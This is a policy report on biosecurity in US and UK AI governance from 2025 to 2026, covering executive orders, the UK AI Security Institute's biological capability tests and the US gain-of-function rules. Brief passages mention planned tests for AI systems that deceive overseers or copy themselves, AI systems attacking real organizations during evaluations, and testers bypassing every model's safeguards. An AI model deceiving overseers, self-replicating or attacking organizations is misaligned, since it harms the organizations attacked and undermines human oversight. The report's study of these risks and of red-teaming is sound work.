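# Biosecurity in the security-framed AI policy of the United States and the United Kingdom, 2025 to 2026

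## Background: the threat, the safeguards and the political turn of early 2025

Biosecurity means measures to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, as distinct from biosafety, which prevents accidents. For decades it was mainly the responsibility of defence ministries, health agencies and laboratories. From 2023 it also became part of policy on artificial intelligence, because officials in the United States and the United Kingdom feared that AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon. This was then one of many concerns about AI, including biased software, misinformation, lost jobs and systems that escape human control. During 2025 both governments narrowed their focus and spoke less of AI safety and more of security and competitiveness, but their concerns still included biological and chemical weapons. Official papers often group these with radiological and nuclear weapons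 under the abbreviation CBRN.

A government can keep talking about a risk after letting the rules that address it lapse, or keep the rules after it stops talking about the risk. To tell which happened in the United States and the United Kingdom, readers need to know how AI might contribute to a biological attack, where a government can intervene, and what safeguards the two governments had in place when the politics changed in early 2025.

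### Chatbots and biological design tools

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two kinds of AI that worry biosecurity specialists for different reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and could help more people do what experts can already do. Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules, and might extend what experts can do. If both kinds improve together, experts' new abilities could also spread to other people.

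A chatbot offers a novice more than a search engine does, because it combines many sources, explains them at the reader's level and can raise points the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected the larger effect to come later, from models that help when an experiment goes wrong. The obstacle there is tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had a virologist with a doctorate and the relevant written protocols, but he still failed in the laboratory. Some tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as pipetting, and written advice hardly helps with it. But a good assistant might supply much of the knowledge that is scattered among several specialists, or that a colleague could put into words, such as small adjustments to a procedure.

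Measured results so far are consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies of uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do a harmful task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. On computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. In a randomized study of 153 people doing real laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve task completion, though participants got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. The laboratory study is more relevant to an actual weapon, but newer models have since surpassed those it tested, so it does not show what a novice could do today.

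The main concern about design tools is that they could raise the maximum harm a biological attack could cause. Scientists have used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses proved viable in the laboratory. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone had designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed by experiment that it worked. They also caution that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, because an agent capable of mass harm would need several further properties at once. Sandbrink's concern was that future tools might combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. He also thought the tools might make biological weapons more attractive to states. The US military never included its biological weapons of the 1960s in its war plans, because they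 did not store well and might have harmed friendly troops, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that objection. In 2023, Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress updated in November 2026, still stresses that somebody must physically make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works.

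### From advice on a screen to a weapon

After getting a good answer from a chatbot, an attacker still has to acquire biological material, handle it successfully in a laboratory, produce enough of it, keep it effective, and release it in a way that reaches people. Help with one of these steps does not carry over to the next, and past efforts have failed at each. Sandbrink notes that secrecy made large teams hard to coordinate in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Iraq never used the weapons it had, probably because its leaders doubted their effect and feared retaliation.

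The effort needed has nevertheless fallen. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the decline. The American programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members and completed many of the steps before it failed. In 2017 two Canadian scientists rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus for medical research, partly from DNA they ordered commercially, for about $100,000. These examples show falling costs and smaller teams, but they give less evidence about novices, since everyone who did the technical work had training.

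Uplift also depends on who the attacker is, so Chan and colleagues want evaluators to measure it separately for different groups. A person working alone gains information but still lacks skill and equipment. An organized group can pool both, so the same advice helps it more. An insider at a laboratory or company can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A state gains least in relative terms because it already employs experts, though a small gain on top of large resources could matter more in absolute terms.

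### Where policy can act

Governments can intervene mainly by testing the models, asking for safeguards in them, and checking who obtains the physical materials.

Testing means finding out what a model can do, ideally before release. Specialists ask it hard questions, try to get it to give harmful help (red-teaming), or compare people who use the model with people who do not. The weakness of testing is that scores are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems even though no one has shown that its user could carry out the whole task.

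Safeguards for AI models include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, leaving dangerous data out of its training and restricting who may use it. They work less well for biological design tools, which mostly handle sequences and structures rather than requests in ordinary language that they could be trained to refuse. Most safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

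Checks on physical materials apply whichever AI model an attacker used, and the best-known of them is synthesis screening. Laboratories often order custom DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers. Before shipping an order, a supplier that screens compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, meaning stretches that a screening rule links to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It also verifies the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If the order still looks suspicious, the supplier can refuse it and report it to the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, already follow a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers. *Public Comment Response to RFI*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes synthesis as the bottleneck through which a digital design must pass to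 become a physical thing. Screening has usually looked for similarity to known hazards, but design tools can make a protein's sequence look unfamiliar while keeping its function. Suppliers' software has improved since researchers disclosed this gap, but the gap has not been permanently closed. Screening by suppliers also misses DNA or RNA made on benchtop synthesizers, machines that users run in their own laboratories, because no outside supplier sees the order.

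### What stood in January 2025

The main American instrument was *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It refers to biological weapons throughout. Most scrutiny was to fall on large general-purpose systems that the order called "dual-use foundation models". The first example in its definition is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, followed by models that enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

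Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Department of Commerce require developers of such models to report their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of their red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The duty applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Specialized biological models are far smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold alone would have exempted nearly all of them.

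A separate section dealt with CBRN threats alone. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, and the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. He also told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework encouraging DNA suppliers to screen orders. Agencies that fund life-science research were then to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had no direct obligation to screen, and buyers without federal money were not covered. OSTP published the framework (the "2024 Framework") in April 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raised a problem with the wider plan in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*: existing rules on dangerous research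 did not adequately define what level of risk should cause concern, so it was unclear how experts would judge the risk with and without AI tools.

The same document also contained a commitment to equity and civil rights. In it, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and made protecting workers, consumers and privacy guiding principles alongside safety and security.

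The two national AI safety institutes also began with mixed remits. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body of the Department of Commerce. Biden's order gave NIST the task of writing guidance on red-teaming and on evaluating dangerous capabilities, including those related to biosecurity. The British institute was to study chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over very capable AI. Its remit also partly covered misinformation and bias, as Meyer (2025) recounts in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

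President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. This ended the presidential instruction on which the reporting scheme rested. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation. He gave none specific to AI or biosecurity, so the revocation does not show that he thought biological misuse of AI did not matter.

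Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had already produced under Biden's order, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. This left the future of the 2024 Framework uncertain. When the new administration asked for advice on its coming AI policy, NTI urged it to strengthen the Framework and pointed out that DNA suppliers had voluntarily committed to screening long before Biden's order.

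### The Paris summit and the security framing

Three weeks after the revocation, heads of state, executives and campaigners met in Paris for the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted over 1,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The summit was the third in a series that Britain had opened in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, observed that the series was becoming less and less about safety. Macron's own themes were innovation, investment, the environment and access to AI for everyone, so the emphasis was already shifting before any American spoke.

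According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, heavy regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also advised suspicion when large companies ask for safety rules, which may protect them from smaller rivals. Biological weapons were not among the four points, but Vance did discuss security. He spoke of authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to guard American technology against "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten the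 public.

Supporters saw the speech as a change of principle. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed it as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's declaration. Meyer reports that the United States apparently objected to excessive regulation, though many observers thought the passages on inclusive AI and digital divides had ruled out an American signature anyway. Britain's refusal was more surprising. British officials cited concerns about "global governance" and national security, and within days they had renamed their institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer saw the change of mission as part of a strategy to stay aligned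 with Trump. The timing makes this plausible, but he quotes no official who confirms it, and the institute's chair maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

This report uses *security framing* to mean the outlook that the two governments came to share in these weeks, which focused on misuse by adversaries and criminals and set aside bias, misinformation and general precaution. Biological weapons fit this framing easily because they involve an enemy acting deliberately and were a national security concern long before chatbots existed. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration counted biological threats among the most serious facing the country in its 2018 National Biodefense Strategy.

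Biosecurity fits less easily into a security-framed policy where it relies on precaution. In 2023 Sandbrink admitted that the evidence was thin but argued that it would be prudent to prepare anyway. Testing a model before release is a precaution, and so is checking every customer who orders DNA, since almost all of them are honest. A government that rejects precaution in general but still wants these measures must either hold that the biological danger is already well enough established or treat biology as an exception.

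## The UK AI Security Institute, renamed in February 2025

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute in November 2023 so that officials would not be surprised by what new AI models could do. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it in February 2025 and said that it would have a "renewed focus" but that its work "won't change". The institute did continue testing AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks, with a larger staff. It is less clear what happened to the rest of its original remit.

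### What ministers named, dropped and added

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, published its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. DSIT planned four kinds of test. One covered abilities that could help someone do deliberate harm, including biological and chemical science, cybercrime and large-scale disinformation. Another covered effects on society, such as biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. The other two covered the strength of a system's safeguards and loss of control, for example an AI system that deceives its overseers or copies itself elsewhere. DSIT wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" and argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies at least as well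 to biological weapons as to the other risks listed.

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks, then cyber-attacks, then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counts as bias.

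Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations are adopting AI responsibly.

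"Always" is wrong as an account of the founding remit. DSIT had included bias and discrimination in one of its four kinds of test, and had suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. But DSIT had not listed freedom of speech as a subject for testing, so there Kyle was ruling out work that nobody had planned. He may have had Vance's Paris speech in mind, but he did not give that as a reason.

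The status of two other risks from 2023 was less clear. The list in the press release omitted disinformation without comment. It also omitted loss of control, but Kyle raised that risk in his speech and again in both parliamentary documents, where he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves".

The government announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organization, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team was new, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Dstl partnership may have predated the announcement. The press release used the future tense, but Kyle's letter described scientists who already "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess dual-use scientific capabilities, those useful for both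 legitimate research and weapons. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, "open or closed", though DSIT had included open-source systems in the institute's scope from the start.

### Did the work change?

The AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers by February 2024, according to one of its progress reports. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, put the technical staff at more than 100, the annual budget at about £66 million, and government funding in 2025 at £240 million. A New York Times profile from May 2026, which The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put total government backing at £360 million. These press figures are hard to reconcile, and none of them shows how much goes to biology, but they do show that the government did not scale back the institute after renaming it.

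In March 2025 the AI Security Institute described its plans for technical solutions to both misuse and loss of control. In its research agenda that May, it again proposed to develop remedies as well as measure risks. By February 2026 it had helped raise £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. As part of its work on criminal misuse, it published posts on future crimes, child abuse images and fraud. It also continued to test some models jointly with its American counterpart.

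Much of the institute's earlier work on society also survived. After the renaming, it studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, how far they flatter users and how much they raise productivity at work, none of which fits easily under "security". However, no title or summary in the institute's list of posts mentions bias or discrimination, either before or after February 2025. Titles are a rough guide to a team's research, but these suggest that Kyle described the institute's practice more accurately than its remit. The commitment on bias that he abandoned had apparently produced little published work.

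Kyle listed biology first, but in 2026 the institute published more than ten posts about AI and cyber-attacks or cyber defence, and two that it classed as chemistry and biology. This does not necessarily mean that it does less biological work, because it withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and biological results are probably the riskiest to publish. The year's incidents also concerned computers, with several AI systems, including one that the institute was testing, attacking real organizations during evaluations.

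Political attention also shifted to loss of control. The press release of February 2025 had left it off its list, but less than two years later it had become the government's main public worry about AI. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned about systems that improve themselves without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee them. Burnham then called for an international agreement based on human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he wanted AI kept out of the hands of "bad actors", but it does not mention biological weapons.

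### Tests of chemical and biological ability

The AI Security Institute's fullest public account of its biological work is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing more than 30 advanced systems. The institute mainly tests large language models, so the results are less informative about biological design tools.

The simplest tests are written questions. The institute has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. To gauge their difficulty, it gave them to people with relevant doctorates or equivalent professional experience, which could include several years in biosecurity policy. These people averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Other questions test troubleshooting, which means working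 out why an experiment has gone wrong. Some of these include photographs, for instance of bacterial colonies in a dish, and are written the way a novice would ask for help.

| Test | Human experts' score | When a model first did better | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% better than experts |
| Biology troubleshooting, text only | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% better than experts |
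| Troubleshooting with images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Ahead of experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so a model that does almost 90% better than experts who score 44% gets a little over 80%. The troubleshooting results matter most for biosecurity, because Sandbrink expected troubleshooting help to have the larger effect. Models could already give this help in 2024, at least on written questions.

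The institute asked models to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for several dual-use procedures and scored the results out of ten. A score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. The institute then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores were valid. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. They write a protocol in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours, and they can adapt the instructions to the reader's level of knowledge.

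In a separate study, the institute measured uplift directly. It asked people without relevant expertise to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a live virus from its genetic material. Some used advanced AI models and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", but the figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio, and odds compare successes with failures, not with all attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 100 people succeed using the internet. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or 54 successes in 100, which is less than three times as many. The confidence interval gives a range of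 about 41 to 66 successes. The effect is large on any of these figures, but it is an effect on writing a feasible protocol, not on making a virus.

The institute's evidence on novices in the laboratory is much thinner. It reported that in internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. A wet laboratory is one where people handle liquids, cells and other physical materials. The statement comes without a success rate or a comparison with novices who had no model, so it does not establish how much the model helped. The link with heavier use is also open to another explanation, since determined people may both ask more questions and do better work. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the results, nevertheless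 told the public that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". That goes further than the published evidence, including the inconclusive randomized trial in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The institute had AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with tools such as web search, design plasmids. These are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agents could retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases, even when the instructions were general, but they struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. The institute still estimated that AI assistance might cut the work from weeks to days.

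These tests show that models have become good at many separate parts of laboratory science, but not that someone could put the parts together. The UK government acknowledged in the December press release that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use". The tests also do not cover access to materials, which separate guidance on DNA orders partly addresses in Britain. Other weaknesses could make the estimates too high or too low. AI models grade many of the answers, and the institute is still working on how to confirm that they grade reliably. It also believes that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do, and the results cover only models released up to October 2025. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by repeating the riskiest tests, because the institute keeps those tests secret for good reason.

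DSIT promised to publish the *Frontier AI Trends Report* regularly, but the institute's list of posts included no second edition by late November 2026. The new biological work on that list is two studies from 26 October 2026, both about specialized biological AI. In one, the institute found that leaving dangerous data out of training protected open-weight protein models well, but that further training by a user might undo the protection. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting access to such a tool, since a determined user could have an agent recreate it. These studies begin to address design tools, which the 2025 results mostly did not cover.

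The institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the best-defended models have become much harder to misuse for biology.

### Criticism of the new name

Critics of the renaming made two complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the turn towards defence. Khlaaf (2025) took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government wanted to use advanced AI in defence and national security. She considered that dangerous in itself, because the models have security flaws and adversaries may extract sensitive data from them. She feared that the institute would approve such systems before they were ready, after only a superficial check. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

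In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle described a narrower purpose for the partnership. The scientists were to assess what AI could contribute to dual-use science, which is close to what a biosecurity specialist would want from a defence laboratory with expertise in chemical and biological weapons. Nothing in the February documents makes the institute responsible for approving AI for military use. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement to explore the use of AI in public services with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which the institute tests. A government that hopes to benefit from a company's products has some reason to treat them leniently, even if its testers do not. The institute's published results do not look lenient, since it found weaknesses in every system, but it depends on developers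 for access.

The other complaint was that the public had lost some protection. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) described the change as a significant departure from the original mandate, under which the institute was to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The government replied that the institute had always focused on security, and Kyle pointed to the programmes elsewhere in his department. But in 2023 DSIT had promised that a government body would test the most advanced models for discriminatory behaviour. The programmes, as Kyle described them, do not replace that testing, and he did not name anyone who would take it over.

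### No law behind the tests

The institute has never been a regulator. DSIT ruled that out in 2023 and said the institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Labour seemed likely to change the institute's position. The party's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Jackson reports that Kyle's planned AI bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, which the government funds but ministers do not run from day to day.

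That bill never appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement on it by September 2026, two months after Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Burnham abolished DSIT, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* describes, and the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal authority.

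In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace human authorities. A chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon would probably fall outside that definition, because the damage would come from the user. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one had none. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights separately called for a new AI bill.

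The institute therefore tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the weakness of that arrangement became clear in September 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed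 about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could require testing before a company sold a model in Britain, but it could not stop the American government from asking American companies to hold a model back. Without such a law, the institute can look for biological dangers only in the models that developers, and perhaps the American government, let it see.

Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The bill closest to becoming law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*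 reports that ministers intend to amend it to cover serious AI incidents, but the bill concerns attacks on computer systems, not biological misuse. On 30 November 2026 Burnham promised to pass it and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. His Budget had also put another £500 million into programmes including frontier testing and cyber defence. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

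## Executive Order 14292: biosecurity as control of dangerous research

Biosecurity remained part of British AI policy mainly through the AI Security Institute's testing. In the United States, it also had support for reasons that had little to do with AI. President Trump and several of his health officials believed that a laboratory accident in China had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and they wanted to stop the kind of research they blamed for it. On 5 May 2025, less than four months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which does not mention AI.

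### Laboratory accidents as a biosecurity problem

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Most of it is mundane, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. For example, scientists may alter a pathogen so that it grows well enough in the laboratory to study. The controversy is over experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research*, Kristin Matthews of Rice University argued that without such work scientists would lack the data to find treatments quickly when the next coronavirus appears. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, replied that an altered pathogen could cause a pandemic if someone released it, by accident or on purpose.

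This argument predates COVID-19. The Obama administration paused funding for some of the research in October 2014, but the pandemic made the argument partisan. Trump has long held that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Fierce Biotech notes that he has no direct evidence for this and that most scientific evidence points to a natural origin, since the virus resembles other bat viruses and has a known link to a Wuhan market. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), nevertheless promises protection from "lab accidents and other biosecurity incidents" and lists COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu as likely examples.

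Officials extended biosecurity from deliberate attackers to scientists who mean no harm when they called a laboratory accident a biosecurity incident rather than a biosafety failure. This also gave biosecurity a political constituency that had no particular interest in chatbots.

Democrats had worried about the same research. Biden's science office, OSTP, tightened the rules in May 2024, and the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The new policy combined two older review systems, one for research that others could misuse and one for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump ordered its replacement the day before. Universities had already prepared for it by then, according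 to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### What Trump ordered

The order restricts research mainly through federal money. Trump directed OSTP to issue guidance telling agencies to immediately stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in any country whose oversight fell short of American standards. Other life-science research in those countries would also lose funding if it could reasonably threaten public health or security. Within the United States, agencies were to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research at least until OSTP had written a new policy.

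He also set three deadlines, and OSTP missed all of them.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise or replace the rules on screening DNA orders (90 days) | 3 August 2025 | New policy on 5 November 2026 |
| Revise or replace the 2024 research policy (120 days) | 2 September 2025 | New policy dated 20 July 2026 |
| Develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding (180 days) | 1 November 2025 | Still a task for a working group in July 2026 |

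The third task was the most ambitious. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that earlier policies had not covered privately funded research. Trump asked for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" this research, and for a proposal for new legislation wherever the government lacked the power to do so.

Trump wanted tougher penalties for violations in federally funded research. Every life-science grant or contract was to include a term letting the government immediately withdraw current funding and bar the recipient from new life-science grants for up to five years. One person's violation could count against the whole institution. Recipients also had to accept that their compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain public money through false statements.

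Within two days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew the notice that would have implemented the 2024 policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a further notice, issued in June, on suspending or ending current projects. So for more than a year NIH had a pause on the research but neither the 2024 review system nor a successor.

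Trump's officials gave dangerous research a lot of public attention but had few people to write the rules, which may explain part of the delay. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relays an August 2026 article from The Washington Post, reports that Biden's White House had roughly 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of his term and that few remained under Trump. At times nobody there worked on the subject full time. The small group in place by August 2026 included a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time employee of RAND, a research organization.

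### Outcomes instead of a list

OSTP's new rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated 20 July 2026. Health officials announced them on 28 July, almost eleven months after the deadline. The rules prohibit federal funding for research with a biological agent if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

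- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second condition is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious losses in agriculture. For example, a federally funded team that repeated the 2017 reconstruction of horsepox would achieve the seventh outcome, because the virus was extinct, but the ban would apply only if the work could also have such consequences.

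OSTP lets agencies fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that experts would expect to produce one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". A single government-wide review body must first consider the risks and recommend any changes needed to keep the project outside the banned category. The policy therefore relies heavily on the difference between a substantial risk and a non-trivial likelihood, but OSTP put no number on either. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advised institutions to develop defensible procedures for telling the two apart.

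The health department, HHS, says the new approach looks at the possible consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens", which somewhat overstates the contrast. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) reported that Biden's officials had already replaced a short list with broad categories. The outcomes in Trump's order also resembled those in earlier policies. In 2026, OSTP added an outright ban, where earlier policies had mostly required review, and extended the scope to any biological agent. The wider scope is useful against AI-designed organisms, since nobody can list an organism before it exists. A footnote specifically includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

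The White House had criticized the 2024 rules for relying on "self-reporting", but the new rules still start with it. The scientist in charge of a project must state in writing whether the work falls into either category, and the institution must certify that the answer is right. The new rules add more checks on those statements. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and scientists who discover that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognize and report such work can lead to the five-year funding ban.

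Privately funded research remains largely outside these rules. A university that receives federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others fund. OSTP only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar procedures, and warned that they might otherwise lose eligibility for future funding. It acknowledged in the first footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found no general federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme that controls listed agents and toxins.

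### Computer designs and laboratory work

The policy addresses AI in a short passage on research done entirely by computer. It allows scientists to develop biological models and software, and to use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. These entities are countries, institutions and individuals on published government lists. The policy applies in full when a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent.

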